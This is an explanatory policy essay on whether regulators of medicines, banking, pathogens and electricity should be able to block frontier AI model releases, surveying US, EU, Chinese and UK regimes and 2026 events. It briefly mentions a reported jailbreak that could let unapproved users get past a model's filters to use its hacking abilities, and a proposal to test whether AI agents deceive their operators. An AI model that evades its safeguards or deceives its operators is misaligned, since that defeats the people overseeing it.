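# Should domain regulators be able to veto frontier AI model releases?

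## What a domain regulator's veto over a model release would mean

A domain regulator's veto is a proposed legal power to block a new frontier AI model, or set conditions for its release, because the model might do serious harm in the regulator's field. A *domain regulator* is any public body legally responsible for a field other than AI, such as medicines, banking, pathogens or electricity. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

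### Why one model reaches many fields

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI systems that each did one job. A lender, for example, would collect records of past loans, mark which borrowers had defaulted, and train a model to predict whether new applicants would default. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such systems task-specific. The developer of a general-purpose model instead hides words in a vast body of text and trains the model to predict them. A model that does this well has built an internal representation of the text, which is also useful for tasks the model wasn't trained to do.

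Putting the model to a new use takes written instructions or a little further training (fine-tuning). Wang and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and without the developer knowing what they want it for. So a developer can end up supplying hospitals and trading desks without having planned for either. The European Union's AI Act uses this breadth to define a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

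The model is the trained network. People normally use it through a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and filters that block some requests. The same network can summarise a patient's notes, assess a loan, advise on growing a virus and look for security flaws in the software that runs an electrical substation. The filters may determine whether it does the last two for a stranger.

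### What counts as a release

*Release* means making a model available outside its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models that anyone can download with their training data and code and use without restriction. For a regulator, the main forms of release are offering the model as a service, giving access to chosen partners, and making the weights downloadable.

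When a model is offered as a service, users send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten filters or withdraw the model. Partner access works in much the same way for a short list of customers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave supervised access to a consortium, Project Glasswing, so that members could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. Members included the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

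Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back after publishing them. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and use it in healthcare or finance, where the developer cannot monitor it.

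Many developers combine these routes in a *staged release*, which begins with selected users or restricted abilities and widens later. The stages can be months or days apart. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the dates for several models. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. The Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, though few people could run them at home because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips. A regulator that began its review when the Kimi K3 service opened would have had eleven days before the weights were published, which cannot be undone.

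### Who the domain regulators are

Many countries already govern AI partly through rules for particular fields. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a legal instrument as sectoral if it governs a field of activity, such as health or elections, and contains AI provisions. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had such instruments, across nine sectors, while the other ten relied wholly on cross-sector rules.

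In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, including devices that run on AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of several federal financial regulators, supervises national banks. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the mandatory reliability and cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid.

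Biosecurity has no equivalent single regulator. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme that registers laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The National Institutes of Health sets safety rules for genetic engineering at the institutions it funds, and the Department of Commerce controls exports of certain pathogens and laboratory equipment. A statute that gave a biosecurity regulator a veto would have to choose one of these agencies, require them to act together, or create a new one.

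These bodies mostly deal with firms and laboratories in their own fields. In lending, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes rules on how a lender tests its model, what reasons it gives an applicant and how it reaches the credit decision, which is the regulated act. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the usual arrangement as layered, with frontier rules for extreme harms such as biological or cyber attacks and sector rules underneath for harms such as discrimination. A domain veto would join the two layers, because a sector regulator could block the release of a model that lenders and device makers both use, as well as regulate the firms in its own field.

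### An invented model: Tern

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Tern. Tern finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes code that exploits them. It helps a trained biologist plan and troubleshoot experiments with viruses. It also does the work of a good credit analyst and can place trades. All of these abilities come from one set of weights. The developer wants to give thirty vetted partners access first, open a public service a month later with filters against dangerous cyber and biology requests, and publish the weights after six months.

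Tern is fictional, but real releases have followed a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, which Anthropic presents as strong in coding, finance and the sciences. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

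Officials can make the mistake of approving Tern when they should have stopped or restricted it, which is a *missed danger*. They can also block it when they should have allowed its release, a *wrongful refusal* that prevents partners from using it to repair their own software. Some of Tern's dangers are *cross-domain risks*, which no single agency covers because they affect several regulated fields at once or fall outside all of them. For example, Tern could find a flaw in software that hospitals, banks and power companies all run.

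### From information to a final veto

"Giving regulators a say" can mean very different things. Suppose that a *central AI authority*, a single public body that makes decisions about frontier models as such, has reviewed Tern and wants to allow its release, but a banking regulator objects. The table lists the forms of authority the regulator could have, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of authority | What the banking regulator can do about Tern | Who decides if the two disagree |
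|---|---|---|
| Information | See the release plan and test results | The central authority |
| Consultation | Give a view that the authority must ask for but need not follow | The central authority |
| Duty to answer objections | Force a reasoned public reply | The central authority, though a court may review its reasons |
| Time-limited hold | Stop the release for, say, sixty days | The banking regulator until the time runs out, then the central authority |
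| Binding condition | Require, for example, that a person confirm every trade Tern places through the service | The banking regulator on the condition, the central authority on the rest |
| Veto with override | Refuse the release | The banking regulator, unless a named official or committee overrules it |
| Final veto | Refuse the release, with no override inside government | The banking regulator, subject only to the courts and new legislation |

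A central authority of this kind is under discussion in Washington. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. It would be modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it would be less fully public than the authority in the table. Where no such body exists, a domain regulator that objects to a release must take up the dispute with the developer, and if the regulator has only the first three forms of authority, the developer makes the final decision.

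Congress has used most of these arrangements for decades. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) orders American examples by how heavily they burden the deciding agency. One of the lighter burdens is in the pesticide statute, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies about an application to register a product. When the EPA writes regulations under the same statute, it must seek the views of the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services. If they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its own response.

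In hydropower licensing, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must ask interested federal agencies for recommendations. It may reject a recommendation only if following it would conflict with FERC's legal duties, and it must publish findings to support the rejection. Freeman and Rossi call this a default position, which is stronger than a duty to answer but weaker than a binding condition. Nuclear waste law comes close to a binding condition. The EPA sets standards for radioactive releases from a repository, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a repository on terms inconsistent with those standards.

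In the strongest arrangements, a second agency must agree before the first can act. FERC needs the concurrence of the Secretary of Defense before it authorises a liquefied natural gas facility that would affect military training. Of these cases, this is structurally the closest to a domain veto over Tern, because an official with a different mission can stop what the licensing body wants to permit. When two agencies share a decision, each can block the other, as the EPA and the Department of Commerce can over state plans to protect coastal waters.

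Freeman and Rossi explain that a statutory duty to consult can work as a veto. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult the federal wildlife services before major actions. The acting agency formally keeps considerable discretion, but it risks penalties and defeat in court if it disregards the advice. A law that required an authority only to consult the banking regulator about Tern could also come to work as a veto, depending on what happened if the authority ignored the advice.

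### What the law would have to settle

Choosing a form of authority settles only part of the design. Any statute also has to answer the following questions.

1. What triggers an agency's jurisdiction? Lawmakers have often used the amount of computing in training: the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a Californian bill of 2024, SB 1047, used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the Californian line. They would rather use a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. Neither measure separates a banking matter from a biological one. A test of ability in the agency's own field does, and the United States has such a test for cyber: a *covered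 frontier model* is one that crosses the classified threshold set under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

2. What evidence does the agency see? It might get the developer's summary, an account on the service, the weights, or a version of Tern without its filters. If the developer means to publish the weights, the unfiltered version is the one that matters, because outsiders can produce it themselves.

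3. What standard does the agency apply? It could ask whether Tern is dangerous in absolute terms. Or it could ask about *marginal risk*, the danger Tern adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. The statute must also say whether a banking regulator may count benefits outside banking.

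4. How long does the agency have, and from when? Tern's three stages could share one review or each have their own.

5. What does silence mean? Under *approval regulation*, the regime for new drugs, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted the required evidence about it, so silence keeps the product off the market. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies the idea to AI at three gates: training a model, releasing its weights, and offering access through a service. A law can also set the opposite default. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may ship if CAISI misses its deadline. Such a gate is only as strong as the agency's staffing.

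6. Who can overrule the decision, and does it expire? Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for mandatory vetting, calls for decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. That works for a refusal and for a service. It cannot work for an approval of downloadable weights, so a statute might reasonably ask for more evidence at that stage than at the others.

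There are three competing positions on whether domain regulators should have a veto. Under the first, domain regulators would make binding decisions about releases that endanger their fields. Under the second, one central AI authority would decide, with domain regulators as its advisers. Under the third, releases would be unregulated, and regulation would instead cover how hospitals, banks, laboratories and power companies use the models.

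## Who can stop or delay a frontier model release today

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force two models off the market and delayed a third just by asking. No public account describes the regulators of medicines, banks, pathogens or electricity as having a formal role in either decision. European Union law gives the European Commission the power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. China requires a filing with its internet regulator before many public launches. The United Kingdom relies on regulators whose powers mostly begin when someone puts a model to use.

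### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review of new models. The NSA is the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. The White House text divides the work as follows.

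| Task | Who acts | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified benchmark and the voluntary review | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | The White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department |
| Determine what makes a model "covered" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department |
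| Choose the trusted partners who get early access | The developer and the federal government together | Nobody named |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |

The benchmark measures only advanced cyber capabilities. A model that could guide someone through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition. The hypothetical model Tern would probably qualify because of its hacking skill, and its abilities in biology and trading would not count.

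A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". In a staged release, this window comes before the first stage, which for Tern is the release to thirty vetted partners. The order provides no second window before the public service opens a month later, or before the developer publishes the weights. It also attaches no consequence to a bad result.

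Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

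The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The order also relies on existing appropriations, and Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

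On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a power unrelated to it to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export even when the foreigner is in the United States. Anthropic said that it had to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers" to comply.

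Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gathers the reported reasons. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. Officials seem to have feared that a jailbreak, which Amazon had apparently reported, would let unapproved users get around Fable's filters and use its hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

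Anthropic announced on June 30 that the administration had lifted the controls. The interruption lasted eighteen days, and a CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describes weeks of intense negotiations before access returned.

Commerce temporarily held something close to a final veto, with no published standard and no deadline. A Transformer article accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The decision also came after customers had begun to rely on the models, a problem that a review before release would have avoided.

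Export controls work much better for a model that people use through its developer's service, which the developer can switch off, than for a model with downloadable weights. The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude software and technology that are already published, so the Commerce Department would have to act before the weights were published.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

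The request had no publicly known legal force. The White House insists that none of this is approval. An official told CNBC in July that companies took part in testing and meetings voluntarily, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release a model. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have early access to new models. One source linked this to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the administration launched that month. Anthropic had previously chosen its own early users through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same through a similar programme called Daybreak.

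Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single step creates one. It says the export order was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI understood it. The think tank is a consistent critic of the administration and cannot show what motivated OpenAI. But its reading of the incentives is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic turned down a request and soon had to disable two models, and OpenAI agreed to a request it received a fortnight later. The White House official's description fits Executive Order 14409 but is a poor account of what happened in June.

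The power may still be modest. Both episodes ended within three weeks, and the evidence that officials choose the early users comes from anonymous sources. Critics still call the arrangement a licence, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a pending Senate bill that requires approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. That bill and two House proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models.

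### The framework that the government has not published

The three agencies' voluntary framework was due on August 1. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was final, citing an official who gave no details of its contents. The White House invited industry partners to a meeting about it the next day.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the document. Officials had previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The coalition objects that the largest laboratories can prepare for a review whose rules their competitors have never seen.

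Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported anything like this, but the public has no rule to check the choice of partners against, and cannot find out whether the framework gives the FDA or a bank supervisor any role.

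### What has changed since September

In late September the administration turned to promises from companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump at the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and interprets it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

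On October 4 Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026).

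The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. It commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Those subjects overlap heavily with the work of domain regulators. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force's leaders did, however, warn companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and Michael took on building a system for early warnings from the laboratories.

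The accord has had deadlines since December. By December 31, each signatory is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The published commitments do not let an auditor or the government hold back a model.

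The federal testing centre has moved closer to the president. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would work under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

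The US centre for AI safety can test a model but has no power of its own to stop its release. It is also in a weak position to resist pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its evaluations. Some observers hope that proximity to Trump will bring it money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

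### Which regulators had a formal say

Executive Order 14409 does not name the FDA, FERC, any bank supervisor or any agency that oversees work with pathogens. Section 2 does list rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should receive better defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Hospitals and banks could therefore use a model that their regulators had no assigned part in reviewing.

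Section 3 tells the three agencies in charge of the design to coordinate with others "as appropriate". They could have invited the FDA or FERC under that phrase but had no duty to, so it is weaker than a consultation requirement.

Treasury's leading role does not by itself involve financial regulators. Treasury is a cabinet department that answers to the president, manages the government's finances and coordinates policy on protecting the financial sector from attack. Other bodies examine individual banks. Two of them, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, are outside the department. A third, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is formally a bureau of Treasury, but federal law forbids the Secretary to delay its rules or intervene in a matter before it unless another law specifically allows this.

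A Treasury official who helps design the benchmark therefore does not exercise the Comptroller's judgement about whether a national bank can safely use the model. The Federal Reserve lacked access to Mythos even while Treasury was helping to shape federal policy on such models. Treasury is also not among those the NSA must consult about which models count as covered.

CISA is closer to being a domain body with a formal say. It works on the security of civilian networks and infrastructure, it helps with the design, and the NSA must consult it about the threshold. However, most of its work with private operators is advisory. The text gives no role to FERC, which approves binding cybersecurity standards for the grid.

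In the broadest sense, the Commerce Department is a domain regulator whose field is exports, so the country has already seen a domain veto. But the proposal for domain vetoes rests on expertise in a particular harm, such as a bank failure or an epidemic. Export control applies to a kind of transaction, whatever dangerous abilities a model might have. Commerce acted in June over fears about hacking, when the White House was leading policy on the subject.

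The task force has done little to change this. Of its four leaders, only Ferguson heads a regulatory commission, the FTC, which polices unfair business practices and competition across most of the economy. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission but now represents the intelligence agencies.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns oversight of AI models and their uses to different authorities. Article 88 gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's permission to launch.

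The Commission can use its powers once it has a concern. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to the source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

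Financial supervisors have a defined role in overseeing some applications built on AI models. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Article 74 makes the national financial supervisor the usual enforcement authority when a regulated financial institution uses such a system in direct connection with its services. If a bank built a credit-scoring system on Tern and broke the rules, the supervisor could order the bank to correct the system or stop using it, but Tern itself would stay on the market.

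Under Article 88, a national authority that enforces the rules on AI systems may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. A financial supervisor in that position can ask the Commission to consider a model's withdrawal, but the Commission makes the decision.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthen the AI Office's control over systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, but keep the exception that leaves financial institutions with their national supervisors. They also postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring, until December 2, 2027. In late 2026, the Commission can already act against the model, but the rules that supervisors will enforce against its use in lending do not yet apply.

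### China

China comes closest to a general check before public release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the seven bodies that jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The other six were the national planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator, so no bank or medicines regulator signed.

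Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, which describes most chatbots. The filing is not formally a licence, but in practice the internet regulator reviews the submission and publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, so a company has to wait for the regulator before it can lawfully launch a chatbot.

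The joint signature does not give each ministry a veto over a model. Article 16 requires the departments to supervise generative AI within their existing responsibilities, and Article 23 keeps any licensing requirements in other laws. A medical service may therefore need a health authority's permission as well as the filing, but that permission applies to the service rather than the model.

Political content comes first in the assessment. The national standard that developers use to prepare for it lists violations of "core socialist values" first, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of individual rights. The last category covers services that need unusually high reliability, such as medical information and critical infrastructure. The Measures apply to services for the public in China and do not mention publishing weights, so they largely do not cover a company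 that posts a model for download worldwide but serves nobody in China.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no licensing law for frontier models. The government's 2023 white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, under the powers they already had. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It can publish a warning or tell ministers what it has found, but it cannot order a company to delay a release.

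Domain regulators' powers mostly cover how AI models are used. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can keep an unsafe AI medical device off the market. The Financial Conduct Authority can act against a lender that uses a model in a way that is unfair to customers.

UK financial regulators have one power over the companies that supply financial firms. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the services it provides to financial firms, and bar it from supplying them if it breaks those rules. If they barred Tern's developer, British banks would lose access to the model, but hospitals, laboratories and the general public could still use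 it.

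## The case for giving domain regulators a binding decision

No published proposal appears to give several domain regulators separate vetoes over a frontier model's release. People have made each part of the case for such vetoes, but mostly in support of other policies, such as mandatory testing or a single licensing office. The strongest version of the combined argument follows.

1. AI models do serious harm in particular fields. A bank fails, a virus spreads, or part of the grid shuts down.
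2. The agency responsible for that field understands how this happens, and has to answer for it when it does.
3. Companies and politicians under pressure can ignore an agency that only gives advice.
4. Nobody can reverse some of these harms after a release.
5. Companies produce the evidence an agency needs when they cannot sell without it, and otherwise often withhold it.

If all this is true, the agency should have a binding say before the release.

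### Expertise and responsibility

Even some people who have not proposed giving experts a veto support the claim about expertise. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set safety standards for frontier models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who thought that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. The aide suggested using outside testers to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has left the enforcement mechanism for later negotiation.

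The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in 2024. In it, Sarah Myers West, Amba Kak and their colleagues argue that an AI system's risks depend closely on where people use it. Judging whether it works takes knowledge of the field as well as technical skill.

The case for a binding decision rests on responsibility as well as knowledge. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a developer knows its model best but may not know the local regulations, contracts and approval procedures that apply where someone uses it. The paper calls the danger "authority without consequence". It proposes control by the organisations that deploy the models, rather than a regulator's veto, but the same objection applies to a central AI authority. If that authority approved Tern and the model then helped cause a bank to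 fail, the bank's supervisor would have to manage the failure and explain it to Congress.

### Whether advice is enough

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Solender (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". These objections to letting companies supervise themselves support government power of some kind, but they don't establish which agency should have it.

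The events of June 2026 are a better test, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI agreed to an informal request to limit GPT-5.6, but only just after Anthropic's refusal of a similar request had led to export controls. The FDA and the Comptroller of the Currency have no comparable power over model developers, so their advice would be easier to refuse.

Politicians can also disregard advice. Solender reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. An AI authority that answered to such a president might discount a warning from a health or banking agency. A veto would prevent this only if the agency's leaders could use it without losing their jobs. The FDA is part of a cabinet department, and the AI Now Institute notes that the politics of the COVID-19 pandemic led some people to suggest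 making it independent. Political pressure is therefore as much a reason to make regulators independent as to give them vetoes.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

*Final Authority in AI Governance* accepts that anyone worried mainly about irreversible mistakes has good reason to act before release. It cites a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for technical testing of frontier models and for blocking or reversing releases that fail safety standards.

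An emergency shutdown power might make a veto less necessary, but, like the June export controls, it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. It also could not undo the work of someone who had used the model to make a pathogen. Representative Ted Lieu has proposed such a power in a bill that would require companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

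Irreversibility supports a veto much more strongly in some fields than in others. A lender that has wrongly refused someone a loan can reconsider, and a court can order compensation, but nobody can undo an epidemic. This complicates the proposal, because the case for a veto is strongest in biosecurity, which has no single regulator to hold it, and weaker in banking, which has several well-established ones.

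### Market entry and evidence

AI Now argues that the FDA's power over the market has produced knowledge about drugs as well as keeping dangerous ones away from patients. Pharmaceutical companies pay for research because the FDA will not approve their drugs without it. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised AI Now's project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. For the same reason, a regulator might want control over AI releases even if it expected to approve nearly all of them.

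Fines are a weaker incentive than market access. The AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies often treat them as a budget item. A company has the most to gain from cooperating before it enters the market, and the regulator has less influence once sales begin. The FDA can still monitor drugs and seek recalls, but the institute finds that it is much less able to act at that stage and has a much poorer record of success.

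The institute also contrasts approval with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. AI companies usually choose the methods and measures for these tests, and they look for dangers without having to show that the product works. A regulator that controlled market entry could require the company to prove that its product is safe and that it works. The resulting records would help investigators if something went wrong later. *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the certification of aircraft designs to frontier AI, likewise recommends considering approval requirements in any regulatory regime because they promote transparency and compliance.

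By this argument, a banking regulator that could veto Tern's release could insist on a test of how thousands of copies trade during a market panic, though it would still have to know to ask for that test. If it could only comment, it might get whatever test the developer had already run.

AI Now stops well short of this conclusion. It thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best and may face "potentially intractable challenges" with base models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Its argument would therefore suit a medical chatbot built on Tern better than Tern itself. AI Now also takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency or how one would work with existing regulators.

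### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

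Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they built the system. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. Deployment would include publishing the weights or giving access to anyone outside the company, even a few partners. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The department would run classified tests with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or hostile states, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days it would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, possibly including licences or a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

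The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer whose model did badly on every test could still release it after taking part and handing over what the department requested. This gives the department a right to information, backed by an unusually heavy penalty, but falls short of a veto. The bill still comes close to AI Now's argument, because the company has to produce evidence before it can enter the market.

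The department might still be able to delay a release by continuing to ask for material, because the bill does not define what taking part involves or set a deadline for finishing the tests. Vague terms can cause problems for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

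The Department of Energy would test for threats to critical infrastructure, but also for loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties and labour markets, so it would not be acting as the regulator of its own field either. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* attributes the choice to the department's experience with supercomputers and national security research, and says critics will probably ask why an energy agency should have the job. It also quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who considers testing before deployment important but insufficient, and wants the government to collect reports of harm afterwards.

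The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. A year later, the sponsors were still asking for a vote. Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's attempt to pass another testing bill by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### The 2024 Senate framework

An older proposal came closer to a veto. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which would have required a licence before release for models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The sponsors explained in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that they were worried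 about foreign adversaries and terrorists and wanted American companies to keep their lead.

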